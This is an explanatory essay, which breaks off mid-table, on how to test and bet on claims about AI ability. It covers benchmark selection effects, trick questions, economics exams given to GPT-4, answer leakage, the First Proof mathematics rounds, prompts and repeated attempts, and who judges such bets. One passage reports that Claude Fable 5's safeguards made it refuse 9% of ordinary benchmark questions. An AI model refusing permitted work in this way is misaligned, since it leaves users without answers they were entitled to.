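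In the paper, four models that had no part in the filter also did badly, scoring from 3.0% (Grok 2) to 13.4% (o3-mini), which suggests that the questions were hard for AI generally. These results aren't fully independent evidence, because developers train their models on similar text and the models tend to have similar gaps. But they rule out the possibility that the exam only collected questions that a few systems happened to get wrong.

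An enthusiast could also draw a quite different conclusion from the same data. The 8% figure doesn't show that in about four out of five attempts, at least one model correctly answered a question an expert had written to stump it. Some of those attempts were probably rewordings of earlier ones, so the share of distinct questions may differ. Three contributors wrote in an article for their university, VUB in Brussels, that finding questions AI couldn't handle had been extraordinarily hard and, for many academics, sobering.

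Scores have since risen quickly. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would exceed 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the record in mid-February 2026 was 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 61.4% on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by an independent testing company. This figure probably understates the share of expert questions the model can answer, because the exam leaves out questions that 2024 models could already answer.

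Human performance is harder to estimate. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. The exam ranges from Biblical Hebrew syllables to hummingbird tendons, so no individual would come close to that score across all of it. The figure describes a hypothetical team with a specialist for every subject. The 90% may also be a little high. When Phan and colleagues had experts check a sample of 200 questions, the experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of them, even after hearing from the question writers. Experts who disagree that often would score about 85%, give or take five points because the sample was small.

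The exam can still be used for a bet. The filter distorts the first scores, but everyone can see them before forecasting. In early 2025, "a model will score at least 50% by the end of 2026" would have been a fair question, because both sides would have seen the same 8% starting score and the filter couldn't have affected models that didn't exist yet. It would have been unfair to use the 8% itself to settle an argument about how much AI knew.

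### Questions chosen because models pass them

Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in the other direction. Suppose a company tests its new model on 20 benchmarks, and the model is exactly as good as its main rival. Chance alone will put it ahead on about ten of them. If the company publishes charts for only those ten, its model will seem to win everywhere, even though every number is accurate.

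Real charts are rarely that extreme, but companies do choose which ones to show. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the company's graphs were "as always somewhat selected" to make its models look good. Most of the graphs showed OpenAI's models matching Anthropic's best scores at a much lower price, and some left out other companies' models. Artificial Analysis still ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead when it ran at its highest and most expensive setting.

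GPT-4's bar exam result is an example of selection by publicity. OpenAI reported results on many exams but displayed this one prominently, and journalists and legal scholars repeated it. Martínez points out that the result was unusual, because half of the bar exam is writing and GPT-4 did much worse on other exams that involve writing. It landed between the 8th and 22nd percentiles in English literature, between the 14th and 44th in English language, and at about the 54th on the writing section of a graduate admissions test. It did not reach a higher percentile than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on any of the three. Anyone who had judged GPT-4's writing by these exams would have thought much less of it.

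Whether such a selection is unfair depends on the claim being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists things the models did in testing, including solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One solved problem refutes the claim that AI can't solve any open problem in physics. To judge how often AI succeeds, a reader would also need to know how many problems the testers tried. Similarly, one silly answer refutes the claim that a model never makes silly mistakes, but doesn't show how often it makes them.

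Two opponents can protect themselves against both kinds of selection fairly easily. They can draw questions at random from a pool that neither of them assembled, such as past exam papers. Or each side can write half of the questions, with a rule that nobody tries them on a model first. With the second method, they also learn where they disagree if the model does well on the enthusiast's half and badly on the sceptic's.

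### Trick questions

Many questions that people post online to "stump every model" are familiar riddles with a detail changed. In one riddle, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon who is about to treat the boy says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version removes the crash and gives the answer in the question: "The surgeon, who is the boy's father, says he can't operate because the boy is his son. Who is the surgeon to the boy?"

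Suppose a model replies "his mother". A critic can easily argue that the model can't have worked this out from the text, which says the opposite, so it must have recognised the riddle and repeated the usual solution. It may then do the same with a contract or a medical history that resembles a common one but differs in one important detail. On this view the silliness of the question is an advantage, because the question requires no specialist knowledge and nothing else could explain the mistake.

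One argument in defence of AI models is that people make this kind of mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, even though they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Someone who knows the surgeon riddle and reads quickly may also say "his mother". Others will assume a typing error and answer the riddle they think the questioner meant, which is often helpful. People expect questions to have a point, and a question that contains its own answer breaks that expectation.

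A tester could settle much of this by giving the altered riddle to a few hundred people who know the original, and to the model as many times. If people answer correctly 95% of the time and the model 40%, the model has a weakness that most people lack. If both score about 60%, the riddle shows only that a familiar pattern is distracting. The tester should also try a version without the famous pattern, such as a violin teacher who is a girl's aunt and says that she can't mark her niece's exam. If the model fails the altered riddle but gets this version right, it can read a stated family relationship, and its memory of the original riddle misled it.

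Some trick questions are unclear. The VUB contributors quote one from *Humanity's Last Exam* that asks the reader to suppose that four sentences are true: cats eat mice, dogs are strictly carnivorous, mice are actually vegetables, and dogs are actually cats. It then asks how many subsets of these sentences are inconsistent. The natural answer is one, the full set, because together the sentences imply that dogs eat vegetables. But the question requires the reader to suppose that all four are true, which is impossible if they are inconsistent, so a careful reader could fail it.

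The way these puzzles reach the public adds a strong selection effect. If 1,000 people try a question that a model answers correctly 99% of the time, about ten of them will see a wrong answer, and only those ten will have something worth posting.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, contains new questions modelled on widely shared examples of elementary mistakes. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be simple and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd. Five models also tried each question four times, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. This is a much weaker filter than the one for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Even if all five models answered a question correctly 95% of the time, there would be a 64% chance of at least one error in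 20 answers.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the 544 questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four closely related versions of a question correctly over repeated attempts. About 73% of the remaining errors across all 18 models came from questions about what is in a picture. Kelly and colleagues argue that this consistency matters because nobody can hand a task over to a machine that sometimes fails at it. That is a fair reason to ask easy questions, but the result is still an error rate on questions chosen because mistakes on them are embarrassing. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* continues this selection by inviting the public to submit, until 15 December, everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

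The blogger Scott Alexander tried the opposite approach in 2026. In *AMA (Ask Machines Anything)*, he suggested that sceptics who don't pay for the best models were forming their impression of AI from Google's search summaries and screenshots of the week's most embarrassing mistake. He invited readers to send in questions for him to put to Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model available to paying customers. He asked for a "real question you're interested in" instead of an "annoying gotcha question", ideally one that would take an hour of searching, comparing sources and spreadsheet calculations.

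Alexander also promised to post the first answer he got, so that he couldn't ask several times and show only the best one. This is a good but incomplete guard against selection by an enthusiast, because he expected to answer only some of the questions and didn't specify how he would choose them. Readers would report whether the answer surprised them, which depends as much on what they expected as on what the model did.

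Answers to real questions can also be hard to check. Anyone can check an answer to the surgeon riddle in seconds, but an answer that replaces an hour of research may take an hour to check, and the person who asked may not know enough to spot an error. Real questions suit a dispute about whether AI is useful for research. Trick questions are a reasonable test of whether a model makes mistakes that no attentive person would make, if someone has tried them on attentive people.

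### Fixing the standard in advance

Even with well-chosen questions, the result can depend on a decision that nobody considered until the scores came in, such as how to score refusals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards made it refuse some ordinary test questions, including 9% of those in *Humanity's Last Exam*. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers handled these refusals differently. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the refused questions in its place, but much lower when they counted refusals as failures.

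Counting refusals as failures is reasonable because a customer who gets a refusal has no answer. But a refusal caused by a safety filter is little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem, which is a reason to leave refusals out of the score. The choice of rule can decide a bet. If a model refuses nine questions out of 100 and answers 55 of the other 91 correctly, it scores 55% with refusals counted as failures and 60.4% with refusals left out. With a pass mark of 60%, the sceptic would win under the first rule and the enthusiast under the second.

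A bet on an exam percentile also has to define the comparison group. For "in the top 10% of candidates", that means stating the month of the exam and whether repeat candidates count, because the choice of group changed GPT-4's percentile by more than 20 points.

Benchmarks can also change during a long bet. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original *Humanity's Last Exam* as a legacy test, and the company's main index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions. Someone who bet in 2025 on "the top score on Humanity's Last Exam at the end of 2026" could now point to two numbers. The bet should have specified the 2,500 original questions and who would test models on them if the leaderboard dropped them.

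## Running the test: fresh questions, prompts, tools and attempts

Two people who agree on the questions and the pass mark still have to pick a model, write a prompt, and decide whether the model may search the web and how many tries it gets. Any of these choices can turn a fail into a pass, and so can an answer key that was online when the developer collected its training data. A bet over one economist's exams raised most of these problems within three months.

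### The Caplan–Barnett bet

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the latest midterm exam from his labour economics course. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, recounts in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan said the result reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts show only AI's best answers. Barnett thought a D was amazing progress, because ten years earlier programs could barely make sense of English, and he challenged Caplan to a bet on later models.

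Caplan's post *AI Bet!* sets out the terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses.
- The AI takes each exam only once, and Caplan marks it on the same scale as his students.
- Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of the six.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept. That person can throw the exam out and replace it with an earlier one. If more than four exams go, the bet is off.
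- The stake is $500, which Barnett paid in advance.

The one-try rule addresses Caplan's suspicion about hand-picked answers, and the appeal protects Barnett, since Caplan does the marking. But the terms set no rules on the prompt, web search or any other tool. A reader of Caplan's newsletter, Bet On It, asked whether Barnett could train an AI on Caplan's lectures and old midterms, which the terms don't forbid.

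OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Another reader, Collin Gray, gave it the same exam, and it scored 73, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that a C in 2023 and a B three years later wouldn't have surprised him. He first suspected that the exam had leaked into GPT-4's training data, because he had posted it on his blog in January. Friends who knew the field assured him that the data contained nothing so recent. GPT-4 also got two of the six true-or-false questions wrong, which counts against leakage because a model that had memorised Caplan's key would have got them right.

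Caplan then ran a better check, using the first midterm for a new course on public policy. He had just written it, so no earlier version existed. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Two of the six questions asked about Caplan's own views, which he had published, and several readers complained that the exam mainly tested whether someone had read his blog. GPT-4's training data may well have included the blog. But his students had access to the same readings, and GPT-4 also got full marks on a cost-benefit calculation that didn't depend on them.

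Caplan called the software "the exception that proves the rule" but did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He doesn't appear to have conceded since, and the deadline is more than two years away. His estimate implies a strong AI, with about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. If the results are independent, that would leave Caplan with an 11% chance of winning.

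Barnett had also run GPT-4 on the labour economics exam and marked it himself, giving it 66. That is close to Caplan's 73, but the marks for individual questions differ a lot. One question was whether severe credit market imperfections should make a selfish person more eager to stay in education. GPT-4 correctly answered "true" in Barnett's run and scored 10 out of 10, but it answered "false" in Gray's and scored 4. Its two answers on the minimum wage were fairly similar, but Caplan gave 17 out of 20 and Barnett gave 8. Taking the lower mark for every question gives a total of 54, which is a B, and taking the higher gives 85, so a single run marked by one person can easily put a model a grade too high or too low.

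### Landsburg's economics exam

Two days after Caplan posted the result of the new exam, the economist Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester posted a very different result on his blog, The Big Questions. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) reports that the older ChatGPT had scored zero on nine questions from his recent final exams. A reader then submitted the same questions to GPT-4, which scored 4 out of 90.

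| | Caplan, labour economics | Caplan, public policy | Landsburg, microeconomics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Six true-or-false questions with explanations, two short answers | Six short answers | Nine problems |
| GPT-4's score | 73 out of 100 | 74 out of 90 | 4 out of 90 |
| Compared with students | Would have ranked fourth | Highest | Students' median was about 75% |
| Lowest mark for an A | 60 | 50 | Not stated |

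The questions explain most of the gap. In Landsburg's best-known one, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. A shopper who likes both equally wants to buy whichever is better for society. GPT-4 recommended the pear, relying on the standard textbook point that competitive markets are efficient, but the correct answer is the apple. In a competitive industry, the price of a pear equals the cost of producing one more, while a monopolist charges more than that cost for an apple. Since the prices are equal, the apple must be cheaper to produce, so buying it uses fewer resources.

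Another question is whether oil companies are more likely to be colluding if demand for petrol is inelastic, meaning that a price rise reduces sales only slightly. Inelastic demand at the current price is evidence against collusion, because companies that were colluding successfully would already have raised the price until customers started to cut back. GPT-4 wrongly answered yes, on the grounds that collusion is more profitable when demand is inelastic.

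Caplan's questions mostly test whether a student can apply a standard argument correctly, while Landsburg's test whether the student notices that the standard argument doesn't fit. One of Landsburg's readers called his questions brainteasers and doubted that a good student from an ordinary microeconomics course would do well on them. Landsburg's own students had practised this kind of thinking in what he described as vast amounts of homework, so their 75% is a demanding human baseline.

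Landsburg also marked more strictly than Caplan. He gave nothing for wrong answers whose individual steps were often correct, while Caplan gave 3 marks out of 10 for GPT-4's wrong answer about licensing mechanics. This explains only a small part of the difference, because GPT-4 would still have scored only 27 out of 90 if it had received 3 marks for every question.

Even the older ChatGPT did very well on a more conventional test. Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, gave it a standardised American exam on introductory economics. It ranked in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics, compared with students who had just finished a first course. Economics exams that year could therefore support either a sceptical or an enthusiastic view of ChatGPT, depending on which exam was chosen.

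Landsburg's exam also shows what can go wrong when someone adapts a test for a machine. He tends to draw supply and demand curves as graphs for his students, but he used equations here because he wasn't sure GPT-4 could read pictures, and he accidentally left out two assumptions. He also got one of his own questions wrong. It asked how many of a town's 20 families would leave if its grocery stores merged into a monopoly, and he answered four. After readers objected, he corrected the monopoly price from $4 to $7.50. At that price, each family loses about $45 a month, but even the family that most wants to stay would pay only $25 to live there, so all 20 should leave.

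GPT-4 still fails, because it claimed that a monopoly would charge no more than its costs and then said it lacked the information to answer. Landsburg also grades the reasoning and forgives arithmetic slips. But someone who only compared final answers with his answer key would have failed a model that solved the problem correctly.

### Leakage and its remedies

A model with web search may find the answer to a question during the test, even if the question is missing from its training data. A reader of Bet On It gave Microsoft's Bing Chat Caplan's new exam question about a pandemic. Bing Chat found Caplan's post, which gave the answer as 80 million people, but then did its own calculation and got it wrong.

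A model can fail a question even when the answer is already online. Landsburg's fruit question and its solution had been online for almost a year when Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024, failed it, according to Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024). Marginal Revolution's *What aspiring economists aren’t being taught* (2024) reports that the latest ChatGPT still failed it that August, when Landsburg wrote that most of his students could solve it. But outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so a pass on an old question leaves doubt about whether the model had already seen the answer.

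The simplest remedy is to write new questions, as Caplan did for his second exam. They stay new only until someone publishes them, so a tester who wants to compare next year's models has to write more. *RealMath*, a mathematics benchmark, partly automates this by taking questions from research papers that appeared after a model's training data ends. That doesn't help if the model can search the web and find the paper.

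Testers can also keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the answer key is right, and they have to trust whoever holds them. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mostly private set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to some of the problems and solutions. Even an independent tester has to send the questions to the company that runs the model. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues turned off data sharing when they tried out their own problems, but Google still kept the queries for three days and OpenAI for 30.

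Varying an existing question takes less work than writing a new one. The reader who had used Bing Chat changed the numbers in the pandemic question and removed one step. In the new version, a ban saves 732 years of life but reduces everyone's quality of life by 10% for a year, and the question is how large the population must be before the ban does more harm than good. The answer is 732 divided by 0.10, or 7,320 people. Bing Chat wrongly replied that it needed more information, but GPT-4 solved the variant when Gray tried it. That is good evidence that GPT-4 could do the calculation and hadn't just memorised "80 million".

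A variant can also reverse the answer. In the 2024 versions of the fruit question, apples come from the competitive industry and pears from the monopolist, so a model that remembered "buy the apple" would be wrong. Claude 3 Opus recommended the apple, but it gave the usual argument for competitive markets, so it probably made the same mistake as GPT-4 instead of recalling the old answer.

The most thorough remedy is to publish the questions but withhold the answers until a deadline. Anyone can then inspect the questions and try any model on them without being able to look up the solutions. The question writers can post an encrypted copy of the answers at the start, to prove later that they didn't change them after seeing what the models wrote. This method requires hard questions whose answers aren't public, and mathematicians have a natural supply of these.

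### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in a project called First Proof. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. The mathematicians had already solved all ten, with proofs of about five pages or less, but had never posted the proofs online or presented them in a talk. They uploaded the solutions in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

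The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems when the organisers tested them, but only two were correct. OpenAI made its own attempt with a model it was still training. It first said that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, then raised the number to six, and mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those. Human experts had worked alongside the model for a week, although the organisers wanted all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI.

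The two results differ in the model, the time allowed, the amount of human help and the people who judged the proofs, so the gap between two and six can't show how much better OpenAI's new model was. Withholding the answers prevented leakage, but the organisers enforced no other rules. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some of the submitted solutions were almost impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done.

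The organisers ran the next round entirely themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. Each system got all ten at once, had 24 hours and received no further input. It could use only models available to the public. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the answers, with at least two referees for each, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

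The organisers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that academic teams had built. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times, splits up the work and checks the results. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this is not a 70% score for any one system, since different systems could have solved different problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put the best single system's score at six or seven.

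The referees' reports show that an unpublished problem can still closely resemble a published one. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar one. Some borrowed his wording and even his labels without citing him. Adapting a known proof is a skill mathematicians use constantly, but solving a problem this way gives little evidence about whether a model can find a new idea. On another problem, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

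The organisers also tried candidate problems on several public models beforehand, and those models failed all ten that made the final list. This filter resembled the one for *Humanity's Last Exam* but was much weaker. It removed only two candidates, both because the result followed quickly from published work.

The third round took place in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system:

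| System | Models | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than they had in June, but the June problems were different and may have been easier or harder.

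This round also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to discourage systems from submitting proofs that were probably wrong. Siege submitted nothing for five problems and got three of the other five right. It therefore solved 30% of the problems, and 60% of its submissions were correct. A mathematician who has to read every proof would care more about the second figure, because finding the error in a convincing but incorrect proof can take hours.

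### Prompts, tools and budgets

Three of the systems in the table used GPT-6 Astra, and they solved nine, seven and four problems. The difference comes from elicitation and from the other models that two of the harnesses added. More elaborate software does not always help, since MerLean did worse than OpenAI's model on its own.

Better results can also cost much more. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. The two additional problems that ProofCouncil solved cost about $926 each, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's seven. Humanize cost about $2,000 and solved none. What AI can do at any price differs from what it can do at a price a mathematician can afford, which is one reason to put a cost limit in a bet, as Marcus and Brundage did.

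The top three systems, ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean, all had web search on. Search may have helped them, but they also shared a base model, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. Allowing search makes the test more like real research, but leakage becomes harder to prevent. First Proof could allow it because the solutions weren't online.

A prompt can legitimately improve a model's performance or give the answer away. One reader of *GPT-4 Fails Economics* got GPT-4 to solve the fruit question twice in a row. The prompt told it to answer as Landsburg, to work step by step and to consider "solely the case of this particular purchase" instead of the general effect of a market structure. Landsburg replied that GPT-4 had found his blog post. The reader answered that GPT-4 had no web access and that the last two sentences of the prompt were entirely responsible for its success.

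The reader was probably right about the cause, but those sentences warn the model about the exact mistake the question is designed to catch, and students received no such warning. Claude 3 Opus also reached the right answer after several rounds of leading questions, but as Marginal Revolution remarked, that isn't much use to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

General advice is fairer because it would be the same for every question. Another reader asked GPT-4 to think "very carefully, step by step" about Landsburg's question on whether cashews are a Giffen good, one that people buy more of when its price rises. Landsburg also gave the new answer a zero. A third reader told GPT-4 what sort of exam it was taking and thought it then earned most of the marks on the first five questions, but that reader did the marking.

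The order of an answer can also matter. Caplan's exam asked for "true" or "false" followed by an explanation. Since a language model writes one word at a time, starting with "false" commits it to a verdict before it has written the reasoning. Readers suggested asking for the relevant considerations first and the verdict last. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, so asking for the reasoning first matters less than it did in 2023. Users can now set the amount of reasoning instead, and First Proof ran GPT-6 Astra at its maximum.

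The largest recent example of a score changing with the test setup comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games with unstated rules. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The ARC Prize team verified the result. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both figures in his review of the model.

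If two people had bet on whether any AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, one could claim victory using the score from the adapted setup, and the other using the score from the standard one. The terms of a bet therefore have to specify which setup counts. The standard setup is better for comparing models, because they all work under the same conditions. The adapted setup is better evidence of what this model can do when someone has put effort into adapting the setup to the task, as a customer with a valuable task probably would.

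### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The number of tries can matter as much as anything in the prompt. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Demanding a perfect score makes success less likely. If a model must get 20 items right out of 20, as one rule in the Marcus–Brundage bet requires, it needs a success rate of about 96.6% on each item to have an even chance, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5.

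| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | All 20 items correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 99.9% | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 12% |
| 96.6% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 82% |

An enthusiast who asks for one success in ten tries and a sceptic who asks for 20 out of 20 can test the same 90% reliable model and get opposite results. Both standards can be reasonable, depending on the task. One success in ten is enough for a mathematical discovery, which needs to happen only once, but it is far too low for a system that prescribes medicine.

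These figures assume that the tries are independent, and often they aren't. Two models could each score 20% on a large set of questions with one try per question. If one has a 20% chance on every question, it will solve about 89% of them with ten tries. If the other only ever solves the same fifth of the questions, extra tries won't help. A tester can tell the two models apart by running each question several times.

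More tries also help only if a person or program can recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program, but an essay or an ordinary proof needs a reader. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searched for proofs to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and used language models to choose which to submit. Its submissions got full marks on four of the six problems. The models had also credited its proofs for the other two, but the official graders gave each of those one point out of seven. The researchers let the search continue after the deadline, and a later proof for one of the two got four points in an unofficial regrade. Both a longer time limit and a better judge of the proofs the system already had would have improved the score.

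The number of problems attempted matters, as does the number of tries at each. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made some progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. The success rate in an earlier announcement was 45%.

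Solving more than 200 open problems is a remarkable achievement, but a mathematician estimating whether the model will solve a particular open problem should start from the 6% success rate. That rate may be too low for easier problems, since Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major ones. They also point out that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI used, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompts contributed to the rest.

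A success proves that a system can do something under the test's conditions, provided the tester has ruled out leakage, human help and a lucky guess. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) notes that such a claim leaves open the expense, the amount of human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the work. OpenAI's first attempt at First Proof showed only what its model could do with experts alongside it.

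A single failure is usually weaker evidence, because the setup may have caused it. In the second round of First Proof, ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault in its connection to a model, so that failure doesn't show whether it could have found a proof. Even ten genuine failures in a row leave some doubt, since a model with a 20% success rate would fail ten times in a row 11% of the time. Failures are stronger evidence when they persist across different models, prompts and tools. In the same round, no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The organisers had tested four setups, so one bad setup is unlikely to explain this.

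If the enthusiast can blame every failure on the prompt, the sceptic can never win a bet. The two sides can avoid this by fixing a budget and a number of tries, and letting the enthusiast choose the model, prompt and tools before seeing the questions. The prompt then can't contain a hint about a particular question, and the enthusiast can't later blame the sceptic for a poor prompt.

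## Who decides the result, and by what rules

The person who decides whether a model passed a test may have money or a reputation at stake, and written rules rarely cover every answer a model can give. People have settled challenge questions in four main ways: one side grades the answers, both sides accept a named outsider as judge, a panel uses its discretion, or a fixed rule determines the result automatically.

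### Four kinds of judge

Bryan Caplan grades the exams in his own bet with Matthew Barnett, although Barnett can appeal to another economist. A sceptic who grades his own bet may know the material better than any outsider, but he also has a reason to be strict about borderline answers, just as an enthusiast would have a reason to be generous.

The investor Nathan Benaich grades his own forecasts every year in the *State of AI Report*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports Benaich's marks for last year's ten forecasts: two right, five partly right and three wrong. His success rate is 20% or 70%, depending on whether "partly right" counts as a hit. Benaich does require a forecast with several conditions to meet all of them. But the last of his nine new forecasts is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee contrasts this with an expert panel that defined AGI as outperforming top-10% experts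 at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. Without a similar definition, Benaich could mark his forecast right or wrong next year and nobody could show that he had misjudged it.

Self-grading can also be careful. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help her review ten forecasts she had made that January. She had given an 80% chance that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year. Fable's assessment was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment but marked the forecast as unclear.

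Another of her forecasts gave a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her it couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper. She decided the forecast had been "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. An outside judge could not have known what she had in mind, and nobody else can check it, so a less honest forecaster could use the same argument to rescue any prediction.

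On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the question *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* depended on when its creator could get one AI to do more than five listed tasks. The creator promised to keep less than 50 units of play money in the market and to post the AI's answers on request. The small stake reduces the motive to cheat, and the published answers let others disagree with the grading.

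Naming an outsider as judge removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records a $1,000 bet between Michael Druggan and an online acquaintance on whether the mathematician Daniel Litt will say, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. The bettors don't have to define "interesting", because only Litt's opinion counts, but they are betting partly on his taste and on his still being willing to answer in 2030.

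Tamay Besiroglu bet Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. This bet probably won't affect Litt's verdict for Druggan, since research can be interesting without reaching that level. Druggan would need a different judge if the two questions were more similar.

An automatic rule needs no judge if its terms are precise enough. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives two of the conditions that Barnett and Besiroglu used in a bet on slow progress. One was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. The other was "a credible estimate" that a laboratory had used more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or hardware worth $1 billion, to train a single model. Someone still has to decide which estimates are credible. The hardware condition also measures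 spending instead of ability, so a company could have met it by training an expensive but useless model.

| Who decides | Main weakness | A useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| One of the parties | Bias in borderline cases | Publish every answer and allow an appeal |
| A named outsider | The result depends on one person's taste and availability | Name a substitute, and ask both people about their own bets |
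| A panel with discretion | Members may apply different standards | Have the members grade sample answers before the bet starts |
| An automatic rule | The result can fit the wording and miss the point | Name someone to handle cases the rule didn't foresee |

Some questions have no clear method for deciding the result. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* planned to settle it by some sort of "general consensus", and declined to bet because that wasn't well defined. Not betting was fair to the other traders, but they still had to guess what the creator would count as a consensus.

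### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose a panel to decide their bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, two months after Brundage left OpenAI, sets out the terms. They bet at odds of 10 to 1 on whether AI systems will be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both men promised to donate whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

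The tasks come from Marcus's earlier lists, without the physical ones such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Four are things that one might expect of ordinary adults, two require expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. Most of them combine something a judge can check with something the judge has to feel or estimate:

| Task | What a judge can check | What rests on judgement |
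|---|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers | Facts about the plot, and any invented events | The characters' motives, and what is funny |
| Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about them | Facts about the plot | Meaning beyond the literal text, and how many errors "reliably" allows |
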